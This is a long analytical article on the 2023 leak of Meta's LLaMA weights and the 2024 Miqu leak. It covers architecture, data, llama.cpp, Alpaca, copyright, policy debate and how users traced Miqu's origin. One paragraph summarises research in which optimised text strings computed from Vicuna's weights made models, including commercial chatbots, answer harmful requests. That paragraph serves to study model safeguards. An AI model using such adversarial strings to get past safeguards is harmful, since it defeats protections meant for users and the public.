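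- SwiGLU, which Google had used in PaLM, sends the same input through two matrices and uses one result to decide how much of the other passes on to a third matrix.
- Rotary position embeddings, from GPT-Neo, tell the model where words stand by rotating pairs of numbers in each token's query and key through an angle that grows with its position, so that a comparison of two tokens depends on the distance between them.

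The paper is just as open about the data. The last column shows how often the 1.4-trillion-token runs went through each source.

| Source | Share of training | Size | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl | 67.0% | 3.3 TB | 1.10 |
| C4 | 15.0% | 783 GB | 1.06 |
| GitHub | 4.5% | 328 GB | 0.64 |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 83 GB | 2.45 |
| Books | 4.5% | 85 GB | 2.23 |
| Scientific papers | 2.5% | 92 GB | 1.06 |
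| Stack Exchange | 2.0% | 78 GB | 1.03 |

C4 is itself a cleaned selection from CommonCrawl, so 82% of the mixture came from one archive of web pages. Meta's engineers removed duplicate lines and non-English pages from the main CommonCrawl portion. They also trained a classifier to recognize the kind of page that Wikipedia cites, and discarded the rest. The books came from Project Gutenberg, which collects works in the public domain, and from Books3, a dataset that Presser had put together some years before he helped distribute the leaked model.

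Touvron and colleagues also published the training settings. Each step used a batch of 4 million tokens, so training took about 250,000 steps for the two smaller models and 350,000 for the two larger ones. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, peaked at 0.0003 for the smaller pair and 0.00015 for the larger, then fell to a tenth of its peak. They estimated that developing the family took 2,638 MWh of electricity. By their figures, the four final runs used 777 MWh, less than a third of that, and the rest presumably went to experiments and abandoned runs.

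The paper reported that LLaMA's 13B model scored 46.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, against 43.9% for OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The 65B model scored 63.4%, behind Google's PaLM at 69.3% and DeepMind's Chinchilla at 67.5%. Touvron and colleagues suggested that it trailed because LLaMA was trained on only 177 GB of books and scientific papers, while the competing models used up to 2 TB of books.

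### What was in the download

A later version of shawwn's download page gives the exact size of the leaked files, 235,164,838,073 bytes, or about 235 GB. The parameter counts in the paper add up to 117.4 billion, which would take 234.8 GB at 16 bits per weight. The download therefore contained one copy of each of the four models and almost nothing else.

This limits what anyone could have learned from the leak. The download was too small to include checkpoints from earlier in training, which would have shown how the models' abilities developed, or the optimizer's records. Meta adjusted the weights with a method called AdamW, which keeps two more numbers for every weight, and someone who wanted to resume training exactly where Meta stopped would need those numbers.

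LLaMA-I, a 65B model that Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions, was also missing. A 16-bit copy would have added another 130 GB. The paper reports an MMLU score of 68.9% for LLaMA-I, 5.5 points above the base model. Outsiders could test the base models directly, but they had to repeat the fine-tuning to check this result.

### First tests of the model

Checking a score such as MMLU requires access to the model's probabilities, which a chat window does not show. For most multiple-choice tests, Meta gave the model a question and calculated the probability the model assigned to each possible answer as a continuation. Long answers are at a disadvantage because every additional word lowers the total probability, so the researchers usually divided the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters. For example, if a 6-character answer scores −12 and a 10-character answer −15, the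 first has the higher total, but the second wins with −1.5 per character against −2. On a few tests they corrected for length in another way. Someone with the weights can calculate these probabilities, but must also copy Meta's scoring rule to get comparable results.

The first public tests were much less formal. People typed in prompts, and many were disappointed. Analytics India Magazine reprinted an answer about the meaning of life that began with happiness and drifted into "I'm not really a party girl." One reason is that LLaMA was a base model and might follow a question with any text that could come after it on the web. Presser advised writing the opening of the desired answer, such as "Simply put, the theory of relativity is", and letting the model finish it.

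He also blamed the settings in Meta's example code. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the program picks one at random with odds that depend on a setting called temperature. A token's probability is proportional to *e* to the power *s*/*T*, where *s* is its score and *T* is the temperature, so a lower temperature favours the most likely tokens more strongly. Presser considered Meta's value of 0.8 far too high and 0.7 perfect, but the difference is smaller than that suggests. If one token scores a point higher than another, the odds in its favour are about 3.5 to 1 at 0.8 and 4.2 to 1 at 0.7.

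Another change Presser made, adding a repetition penalty, probably mattered more. Meta's code lacked this penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens the model has recently used, and without it LLaMA tended to repeat itself endlessly. Presser also restricted each choice to a fixed number of the most likely tokens. He had earlier been unimpressed that the 30B model didn't seem to know who Captain Picard was. With the new settings, LLaMA wrote long and mostly accurate passages about *Star Trek*, and he judged it close to the best version of GPT-3.

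This is one enthusiast's opinion and neither confirms nor refutes the benchmark table, but it shows how an unsuitable default setting can make a good model look bad. People could discover this only because they were free to change the program that ran the model. Presser said his tests depended on the leak, but other early projects did not. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a chatbot that the software engineer Alfredo Ortega built on the 13B model for the chat service Discord. Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately.

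Hardware was the other obstacle. At 16 bits the 65B model takes up 130 GB, more than a single A100 can hold. Stella Biderman, director of EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing demands would be the "number one constraint" on its use, as most people didn't own a machine that could run the largest version. Quantization was already reducing the memory needed. By 5 March a Hacker News user had fitted the 65B model onto one 80 GB A100, rented for $1.50 an hour, by storing it at 8 bits per weight. Others ran the 7B model on an ordinary gaming card.

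### llama.cpp

Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released the first version of llama.cpp on 10 March. Willison (2026) recalled in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* that Meta's code relied on PyTorch, a large Python library, and needed an Nvidia graphics card. Gerganov's program was written in C and C++ and ran on a laptop's main processor, using weights quantized to 4 bits.

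Gerganov already had most of the parts. He told The Changelog, a podcast for programmers, that he had written a small mathematics library, ggml, as a hobby and used it to run GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, which attracted no interest. When OpenAI released its speech recognition model Whisper in September 2022, he realized he had already written about 90% of the code he needed. His version of Whisper used OpenAI's weights unchanged and did the same calculations in C instead of Python. LLaMA is also a transformer, and Meta had published its architecture and working code, so he didn't have to reconstruct the design from the weight files.

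The first version of llama.cpp was crude. In *Minimalistický počátek projektu llama.cpp*, a Czech blog post on the program's beginnings, peberanek (2026) quotes Gerganov's original notes, in which he wrote that he had "hacked" it in an evening and had "no idea if it works correctly". It supported only the 7B model because Meta had split the larger models into pieces and he had not yet worked out how to join them. Its output began coherently but usually got much worse after 30 to 40 tokens, or a sentence or two.

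Simon Willison ran the 7B model on his laptop that evening and the 13B model the next morning. *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) gives the sizes of the quantized files as 4 GB and just under 8 GB. On 12 March someone got the 7B model working on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, at about 10 seconds per token, and a day later someone else ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. At those speeds, a 100-token answer takes about 17 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and 43 minutes on the phone.

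These demonstrations showed that the program worked, but nobody had yet measured how much quality the model lost. On 13 March, Willison (2023) wrote in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that he had seen no robust comparison of the 16-bit and 4-bit versions. The llama.cpp project later published one in its perplexity tables, which show a fairly small loss at 4.5 bits. Also on 13 March, Willison linked to experiments with 3 bits per weight by a team called Nolano.

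It isn't clear whether Gerganov used an approved copy of LLaMA or a leaked one. He could have written llama.cpp with either, and its code contains no weights. Without the torrent, however, the program would have had far fewer users in its first weeks, because Meta had not invited people who just wanted to try a language model at home to apply for access. Its developers did not openly rely on the leak. In April 2023, Justine (2023) described a faster way for the program to load weights and told new users to request access from Meta.

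Open-weight models have since far surpassed LLaMA. In April 2026, Willison used llama.cpp to run a quantized model from the Chinese company Alibaba (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.6-27B*). Its 16.8 GB file is about twice the size of the one he had used for LLaMA 13B. Gerganov had been using the same model almost daily for small programming jobs, according to a comment that Willison (2026) reposted in June. In July, Willison wrote that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, could compete with the best proprietary ones (Willison, 2026, *Oxide and Friends*).

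### Alpaca

On 13 March, three days after llama.cpp appeared, researchers at Stanford University announced *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a version of LLaMA 7B that followed instructions. They wanted to find out whether an academic group could make such a model on a small budget. They needed a good base model, which LLaMA provided, and thousands of example instructions with suitable answers.

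OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, wrote the examples. The researchers began with 175 instruction-answer pairs that people had written for an earlier project. They repeatedly showed the model three of these, chosen at random, and asked it to extend the list to 20 varied tasks with answers. This produced 52,000 different examples for less than $500.

Fine-tuning LLaMA on them took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. That is 24 GPU-hours, about 1/3,400 of the 82,432 GPU-hours Meta had used to pretrain the 7B model. Alpaca was cheap because Meta had already paid for nearly all the computing, and a group without LLaMA's weights could not have made it for anywhere near $100.

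Five of the student authors evaluated Alpaca by comparing its answers with those of text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had produced each answer. The tasks included writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, the margin of error on Alpaca's share of wins is about seven percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between the models. The judges had also built Alpaca, although the blind design reduces the risk of bias.

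A more serious weakness is that such a test favors fluent writing in the expected style, which is what Alpaca had learned from the other model's answers. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, an answer that had been out of date since 1974. They attributed its short answers to the style of text-davinci-003, but they had asked for answers of less than 100 words in their own prompt. The experiment is good evidence that a base model can be taught to respond to instructions on a small budget, and much weaker evidence that a 7B model equals a far larger one in knowledge. It is also weak evidence about the files people were running on laptops, since, as Willison pointed out, the Stanford group had probably tested the 16-bit model.

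Alpaca almost certainly did not depend on the leak. Meta had invited university researchers, among others, to apply for access, and the Alpaca group thanked Meta for releasing LLaMA and kept to its ban on commercial use. The group published the examples straight away but asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights. It also took its public demonstration offline, citing the cost and inadequate content filters.

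The leak mattered more for people who wanted to repeat the work. Anyone with the torrent and the 52,000 examples could make a similar model for about $100 without asking Meta or Stanford. The Stanford group eventually published the difference between Alpaca's weights and those of LLaMA 7B, which users had to add to the original LLaMA weights to recover Alpaca. This would have restricted Alpaca to people Meta had approved, but the torrent had already made the LLaMA weights available to everyone else.

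## Meta's response and the argument over harm

Meta stood by its decision to share LLaMA with researchers. A spokesperson told Vice that the company had shared earlier language models in the same way and still believed this let it "balance responsibility and openness". In April 2023 Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, again defended requiring people to apply for access. She told VentureBeat that many people would have been happy for Meta to open the model completely, but "I don't think that's the responsible thing to do today." Meanwhile, Meta was asking websites to delete the leaked copies. In July 2023 it published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed commercial use.

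### The takedown notices

Meta sent its first removal requests to Hugging Face around 6 March, a few days after the torrent appeared. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, posted a staff message saying that Meta wanted a user's copy removed as "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties", and he warned people not to upload the weights. Vice attributes this message to GitHub, but it probably came from Hugging Face, since Delangue posted it and it refers to a "published model".

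Two weeks later, on 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice through the brand-protection firm OpSec Online against Shawn Presser's page llama-dl. The page held a download script, not the weights, but the notice covered "facilitating the downloading" as well as hosting. OpSec's agent stated that, based on a sample of the forks, they believed all or most of them infringed too. GitHub accepts such a statement when a project has more than 100 forks, so it applied the notice to all 403 repositories, though this did not affect the torrent.

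These notices were sent under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that shields a website from liability for its users' infringement if it promptly removes the material a copyright owner complains about. Websites therefore have a strong reason to comply and little reason to check whether the claim is sound. Meta's agent swore under penalty of perjury only that they were authorized to act for the owner of the right. The notice identified the protected work as "LLaMA", with a link to the announcement, and did not distinguish the weights from Meta's code and documents, which copyright clearly covers.

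A user who thinks a notice is wrong can send a counter-notice. The website then normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. Presser wanted to contest Meta's notice. A counter-notice could have forced Meta either to let his page return or to argue in court that it held copyright in the weights. The dispute produced no ruling on that question.

### Copyright in weights

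*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) concludes that US copyright probably does not protect weights in most cases.

One question is whether weights have a human author. Engineers choose the training data and the method, but a program sets the individual weights. In March 2023, the same month as Meta's notices, the US Copyright Office published its policy on works made with AI. It requires a person to have exercised "creative control" over a work and likens a prompt to the instructions a customer gives a commissioned artist. The policy addresses the output of AI models, not their weights, but Henderson and Lemley extend its reasoning to weights. They argue that someone who picks training data directs the resulting weights no more closely than someone who writes a prompt directs the resulting picture, and perhaps less.

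The other reason is that weights are functional. The copyright statute excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, however they are written down, and a weight file is in effect a procedure for turning input into output.

The best counter-argument is an analogy to ordinary software. In 1983, a US appeals court decided in Apple's case against a maker of compatible computers that copying a program's object code infringes copyright, even though people can't easily read its ones and zeros. Someone who downloads LLaMA also copies every number exactly. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a mechanical translation of text that a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote the weights in any form. This seems right, but a court might still find enough creative choice in how a developer selects and mixes its data. Henderson and Lemley consider a related theory, that weights are a protected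 compilation of the training data, "an uphill battle".

Some people at the time also made the weaker argument that nobody could own LLaMA because Meta had trained it on public data. Much of that data was publicly available on the web but still under copyright. Even when source material is not under copyright, a new work made from it can have its own copyright, as a new translation of Homer does.

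In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a court considered a related question, what Meta may copy to train a model. Authors including the comedian Sarah Silverman sued over the use of their books in training. They claimed that LLaMA itself was a "derivative work" of those books, according to Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta*. In June 2025 the judge granted Meta summary judgment on fair use. He reasoned that Meta's use was "highly transformative", so the authors had to win decisively on harm to the market for their books, and they did not (Sookman, 2025). The ruling leaves open whether Meta can stop other people from copying the model.

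Meta's two positions attracted some mockery. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* picked up a Business Insider report that the company had used copyright to protect its model while arguing against everyone else's use of copyright. The positions are compatible, since training on books could be fair use and Meta could still own the weights. But a strict view of human authorship would weaken Meta's case against Presser, even though it would help Meta answer a claim that the model is a copy of somebody's novel.

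Whether copyright protects model weights matters in practice because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Whoever leaked LLaMA had presumably accepted Meta's licence, but someone who downloaded the torrent had not, so without copyright Meta might have had few legal claims against them. Henderson and Lemley report that no developer had gone to court for damages or an injunction under its terms of use, and they suspect that doubts about the law are why.

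### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 the leaders of the US Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), they put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread.

They asked nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. Several were about the decision to release LLaMA: what risk assessment Meta had made, how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on its own servers instead. Others were about what followed, including how Meta was tracking misuse and whether it had changed its policies. The last two were about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp users, and whether Meta had trained LLaMA on their data.

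The senators had good reason to call the leak predictable. Zuckerberg more or less agreed when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that month that because Meta had shared LLaMA with so many researchers, "it did leave the building".

The senators' comparison with ChatGPT is less convincing. They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note from a supposed son asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. LLaMA was a base model that nobody had trained to refuse requests, so the test mostly measured the absence of fine-tuning. Adding refusals would not have solved the problem, because, as Henderson and Lemley note, there is no reliable way to prevent harmful modification of a model once its weights are public. Meta therefore had no good answer to the senators' question about what it had done in training to prevent later abuse, and neither would any other developer that releases weights.

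VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, though he told staff that week that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach". It is unclear whether Meta replied to the senators in writing. The New York Times (2023) provided part of the answer, reporting that Meta had released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon received more than 100,000 requests.

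According to the same report, Meta's legal and policy staff had objected before the release, when the model was still called Genesis. They warned that Meta would be blamed if people misused it, and Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, told Zuckerberg that open release could attract regulators. This argument among executives complicates the senators' charge that Meta had acted without forethought, but it is not the documented assessment the senators had asked for.

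Embarrassment over an earlier model also contributed to Meta's caution. In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific text, and shut down the public demonstration after three days of criticism. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later gave this as the reason for restricting LLaMA, writing that people "threw vitriol at our face" the last time Meta made a language model available to everyone (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*).

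### Spam, phishing and loss of control

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, made the best-known prediction of harm in a post quoted by The Verge: "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued more broadly in his newsletter that nobody fully knew what such models could do, so each one in wide circulation was another chance for someone to find a dangerous ability. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it.

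Among the defenders, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers who often criticize exaggerated claims about AI, pointed out that people had been forecasting a wave of malicious use for some time, but no cases had been documented. Their definition of malicious use was narrow and left out students who cheated and websites full of machine-written filler. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used spam filter and now ran an AI company, told VentureBeat that spammers would not bother with language models because they had much cheaper ways to produce messages. That is a reasonable point about bulk spam, but it doesn't answer Ladish, who was concerned about messages tailored to the victim, which used to take a person's time to write.

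Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, considered the release an acceptable risk because LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Size is a poor guide to capability here, since LLaMA 13B had beaten the much larger GPT-3. Manning's better argument was that holding LLaMA back would have made little difference to how far such models spread, because by June 2023 an institute in the United Arab Emirates had published a 40B model that he considered better.

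The critics were proved right about loss of control within days, because Meta could not recall the model, although it could shut down a web page. There is much less evidence of actual misuse. The senators cited a Vice report on people who used the leaked model to write Tinder profiles and automate their conversations with matches, which is deceptive but much less serious than organized fraud. The New York Times mentions Stanford researchers who showed that Meta's system could easily produce racist material, but their demonstration harmed nobody.

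In the most serious case, Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that China's army had built military applications on what Goldman describes as an early version of Llama. If that was the first LLaMA, the weights may have come from the leak, though they could also have come from a researcher with approved access. If it was Llama 2, the leak was irrelevant, because Meta had published that model itself.

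Three cases don't amount to the wave that Ladish predicted, but finding so few is weak evidence that it never came, because a phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it and a criminal has no reason to say. The leak also had little time to make a difference by itself. Llama 2 appeared on 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the torrent, and from then on anyone who wanted a Meta model for fraud could get a newer one without looking for stolen files. Harm done with Llama 2 or its successors is evidence about Meta's policy of publishing weights, but provides little evidence about the effects of the leak.

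Stella Biderman of EleutherAI thought that ignoring Meta's conditions would erode trust between companies and academics and "make it harder for people to release things". In Meta's case the opposite happened, at least in the short run.

### The research that followed

The strongest claim for the benefits came from a Google researcher's internal memo, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published on 4 May 2023 in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They had verified that the memo was genuine, but disagreed with it. The researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage (a "moat") over people working in the open, and said the change began with the leak of LLaMA, which gave outsiders their "first really capable foundation model" and was followed by "a tremendous outpouring of innovation".

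Much of it relied on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a fine-tuning method that predated LLaMA and needed little computing power. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, whereas LoRA freezes the original matrix *W* and learns a correction, *BA*, where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* a short, wide one. Each square attention matrix in LLaMA 7B has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, the correction has only 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536. A hobbyist who adapts two such matrices in each of the 32 layers trains about 4.2 million numbers, or 1/1,600 of the model, and can store them in a file of about 8 MB. The memo's author considered these corrections independent of Meta's licence because people could share them without the original weights. This was an engineer's opinion on a legal question, and using a correction still required a copy of LLaMA.

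The memo includes a timeline of the weeks after the leak. These are its main entries after the first version of Alpaca.

| Project | What it added, according to the memo | Reported cost | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-LoRA | Instruction training within hours on one gaming card | Not given | LLaMA |
| Vicuna | Training on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared | $300 | LLaMA |
| GPT4All | A model, and one place to find several others | $100 | LLaMA |
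| LLaMA-Adapter | Images as well as text, after one hour of training | Not given | LLaMA |
| Cerebras-GPT | An open model in the style of GPT-3 | Not given | Random weights |
| Koala | A comparison with ChatGPT by human judges | $100 | LLaMA |
| Open Assistant | A public dataset for training on human preferences | Not given | LLaMA or Pythia |

The pace was real, although the memo contains careless errors. It dates Vicuna to 19 March but links to an announcement from 30 March, and it dates Georgi Gerganov's laptop version of LLaMA eight days too late. It also overstates the quality of the results. The author claims in a heading that people can't tell Koala from ChatGPT, but then reports that judges preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. That would still be true if 30% had preferred Koala, 25% had had no preference and 45% had preferred ChatGPT, which would be a clear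 win for ChatGPT.

It is unclear how much of this work needed the leak. Vicuna and Koala came from university groups, which could apply to Meta for access. Cerebras trained its models from scratch, which the memo says freed people from relying on LLaMA. As with Alpaca, the leak probably mattered most to people without an institutional affiliation. In May 2023, VentureBeat similarly credited the leak, not Meta's release, with giving developers around the world full access to a model of this quality.

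Defenders had also promised better safety research, and some followed. Henderson and Lemley, discussing the weakness of safeguards, cite a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues on attacks that transfer between models. The researchers used Vicuna's weights to calculate strings of text that made the model answer harmful requests, then found that many of the same strings worked on commercial chatbots whose weights they had not seen. They could not have calculated the strings through a chat window. But as university researchers, they could have worked from an approved copy of LLaMA, so the paper is good evidence that access to weights helps safety research and weaker evidence that the leak did.

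### From the leak to Llama 2

The Google memo called Meta "the one clear winner" because outsiders were now improving its architecture for free. In the interview with Fridman, Zuckerberg said that llama.cpp had shown how to run LLaMA more efficiently, and that Meta now needed much less computing for its own copies. He had not yet decided how to release the next model, and The Decoder reported after the interview that it was still unclear whether LLaMA's successor would be open.

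On 18 July Meta released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Zuckerberg publicly explained the release by saying that a more open ecosystem "would unlock more progress" (Fortune, 2023). Mistral later built Miqu from Llama 2.

The best evidence that the leak influenced this decision is what Meta's executives told Goldman in 2024. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said the attempt to restrict access to the first model "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". LeCun said the demand for the leaked model surprised him and other leaders. People wrote to him, Zuckerberg and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, urging them to open it up. "It's so valuable that you could create an entire industry," LeCun recalled them saying. The messages led to weekly calls at which executives argued over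 whether to publish the next version, and Zuckerberg eventually decided to publish it.

If LeCun's account is accurate, the leak created some of the demand that led Meta's executives to consider whether to release Llama 2 openly. But LeCun had wanted open release all along, and he was speaking more than a year later, when the policy looked like a success. He also did not say that Meta would have kept Llama 2 closed without the leak.

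Meta might well have opened the model even without the leak. According to The New York Times, LeCun's researchers in Paris wanted to release Genesis openly before anyone outside had it, and LeCun had long argued that open code would help Meta catch up with its rivals. GZERO Media traces the open approach to early 2023 and to frustration at the attention OpenAI was getting. The 100,000 requests for access would also have revealed a large demand, though some of those people may have heard of LLaMA only because it leaked. But in an interview in April, a month after the leak, Pineau still thought full openness irresponsible. The weekly calls are a plausible explanation for what changed between April and July. At most, the evidence shows that the leak strengthened the case for openness in an argument Meta was already having, and perhaps brought the decision forward.

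### The same arguments in 2026

Much of the case for openness in 2023 depended on the models being weak. Manning said so directly, and Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would have to reconsider if AI approached superintelligence. LeCun told senators in September 2023 that not every model "can or should be open", according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). That argument no longer applies to the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3. Manning's other argument is stronger now, because a developer achieves less by withholding its weights when others publish models of similar quality, but the critics' point about loss of control still holds.

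## Miqu in January 2024: how users identified a Mistral model

Mistral AI, a start-up founded in Paris in 2023, trained Llama 2 further and supplied the result privately to a few early customers. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a copy under the name miqu-1-70b. Stability AI and Meta had announced their models before the weights leaked, but Miqu's uploader named no developer and gave almost no explanation, so users had to work out what it was. Many already suspected Mistral when its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed three days later that the model was the company's.

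### 28 to 31 January

VentureBeat reported that an account called Miqu Dev posted the model on Hugging Face on or about 28 January, and that an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link on 4chan the same day. The upload held three quantized copies in GGUF, the format llama.cpp reads. Miqu Dev listed their sizes in *miqu-1-70b* as 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB, or about 3.0, 4.8 and 5.7 bits for each of the model's 69 billion weights. Miqu Dev did not post a 16-bit copy, which would take 138 GB.

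The model's description was 17 lines long. In the original text, which survives in Hugging Face's *Create README.md*, Miqu Dev called it the first in a "potential series", gave its prompt format as "Mistral", and told users in capital letters not to change its position settings.

Test results and theories about the model soon began to circulate on X. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist quoted by VentureBeat, wondered whether the name stood for "MIstral QUantized". Others thought Mistral itself had leaked the model, which was somewhat plausible because the company liked to release models without explanation. Willison's *Mixtral of experts* describes how in December Mistral had posted a bare torrent link to a new model, Mixtral, and explained it three days later, though it had posted that link from its own account. Other theories were that Miqu was a fine-tuned Llama 2 or a model trained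 to imitate Mistral Medium, the company's best commercial model.

Mensch replied on X on 31 January that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old Mistral model, which the company had retrained from Llama 2.

### The prompt format and the answers

Developers train chat models on conversations in which fixed markers show where each message begins and ends. Miqu Dev labeled Miqu's markers "Mistral", which was the first and weakest clue to the model's origin. Anyone could have written that label, and Mistral's markers were nearly the same as those Meta had used for the chat version of Llama 2. Users could check that Miqu responded well to the format, but an ordinary Llama 2 fine-tune might have done so too.

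Miqu's answers were better evidence, because a leaker can't change a model's behaviour by editing its description. People who had used Mistral Medium found that Miqu replied much like it, though less well on hard questions. Miqu also wrote good French. Nexesenex, a French-speaking hobbyist who made smaller versions of the files, wrote on Hugging Face's *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* page that Miqu was probably the best 70B model they had tried.

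All of this was consistent with either a leak from Mistral or distillation. Someone with a paid account could have collected thousands of Mistral Medium's answers and fine-tuned Llama 2 on them, much as the Stanford group had made Alpaca from an OpenAI model's answers. Such a model would have picked up Mistral's style and perhaps some of its ability in French.

### The Llama 2 layout

Users found that the files had the design of Llama 2 70B. The user 152334H, who converted the weights to another format, wrote code that worked only for that model's tensor shapes. A later version of the script, which maziyarpanahi (2024) posted in *upload miqu ckpt to hf*, loads Llama 2's tokenizer and configuration and changes only two settings, the maximum text length and a number used to encode positions.

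These shapes distinguish Llama 2 70B from LLaMA 65B, a model in Meta's first family that also has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. In Llama 2 70B, groups of eight attention heads share one set of keys and values, so the key and value matrices are an eighth as wide, and the feed-forward part is wider. The shapes add up to 68.98 billion parameters, which agrees with the 69 billion that Hugging Face counts in the converted Miqu files.

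Miqu's use of the Llama 2 tokenizer was also a useful clue. Mistral 7B, the company's first public model, has a vocabulary of the same size, 32,000 tokens, but the tokens differ. A company training a large model from scratch would have had little reason to use Meta's tokenizer when it had its own, whereas one that continued training Llama 2 would normally keep it.

The layout was therefore strong evidence of a connection with Llama 2, but it did not prove that Miqu was derived from it, since another developer could have copied the design and trained a model from scratch. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) later gave statistical evidence that Miqu's weights are not independent of Llama 2 70B's. If anything, the layout counted against the Mistral theory, because Mistral's public models at the time were not derived from Llama 2 and few people expected its private ones to be.

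### The position settings

The two changed settings were the most informative clue. Llama 2 uses the same rotary position embeddings as the first LLaMA, which rotate 64 pairs of numbers in each attention head. For each token, pair *k* (counting from 0 to 63) rotates by *b* to the power −2*k*/128 radians, where *b* is a setting called the base. The base is 10,000 in Llama 2 and 1,000,000 in Miqu.

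A higher base suits longer texts. Llama 2 was built for texts of up to 4,096 tokens, and its slowest pair turns about 27 degrees over that length. At 32,768 tokens, the length given for Miqu, the same pair would turn about 217 degrees, far more than it did in Llama 2's training. With a base of 1,000,000, it would turn only about 2 degrees. But raising the base also changes the angles at short distances, so a developer normally has to train the model further to adapt it.

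Settings in a file can be wrong, but users could test these. Nexesenex measured how well 2-bit versions of Miqu and Code Llama 70B, a Meta programming model, predicted text with different bases. Both models have a listed base of 1,000,000. Lower scores mean better predictions.

| Base | Miqu | Code Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 4.65 | 9.79 |
| 500,000 | 4.66 | 8.58 |
| 100,000 | 4.78 | 7.11 |
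| 50,000 | 4.88 | 6.82 |
| 10,000 | 5.34 | 6.57 |

Miqu did best with its listed base and got steadily worse as Nexesenex lowered the base, so its developer had trained the model with that value. Code Llama 70B showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that its listed value was a mistake.

When Nexesenex increased the passage length from 4,096 to 6,144 tokens, Miqu's perplexity improved from 3.86 to 3.69, while Code Llama 70B's worsened from 5.6 to 154. Miqu could therefore handle texts longer than Llama 2's limit, although 6,144 tokens is far below 32,768.

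These results ruled out both a light fine-tune of Llama 2 and a renamed Code Llama 70B, which Meta released within days of the upload. The only other Llama 2 derivatives Nexesenex knew of with a base of 1,000,000 were in the Code Llama family. Mixtral had the same base and 32,768-token limit, which pointed towards Mistral, but Meta had described the method publicly in 2023 and any well-funded group could have followed it. Before Mensch spoke, the best-supported explanation was that Mistral had trained Llama 2 further, though a careful imitation by somebody else was still possible.

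### Benchmark scores

The early scores explain the excitement. They come from individual users, who ran different copies of the model with different software.

| Test | What it measures | Score | Source and date | Copy tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench | Judging emotions in dialogues | 83.5 | N8 Programs, 30 January | 4-bit |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | About 61% | anton, 31 January | Not given |
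| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 86.5% | Nexesenex, 29 January | 2-bit |
| MMLU, without examples | Exam questions | 74.0% | 152334H, 2024 | Converted to 16-bit |
| MMLU, with 5 examples | Exam questions | 75.5% | Open LLM Leaderboard, undated | Converted to 16-bit |
| GSM8K, with 5 examples | School mathematics problems | 70.4% | 152334H, 2024 | Converted to 16-bit |
| GSM8K, with 5 examples | School mathematics problems | 67.7% | Open LLM Leaderboard, undated | Converted to 16-bit |

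The EQ-Bench result comes from a post that TechBriefly reprinted, in which N8 Programs wrote that Miqu had beaten Mistral Medium and every other language model except GPT-4. A day later, in a post that Second State (2024) quoted, the user anton placed Miqu just behind Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. In *added NOMERGE license*, 152334H published most of the other figures, along with those from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public Hugging Face ranking.

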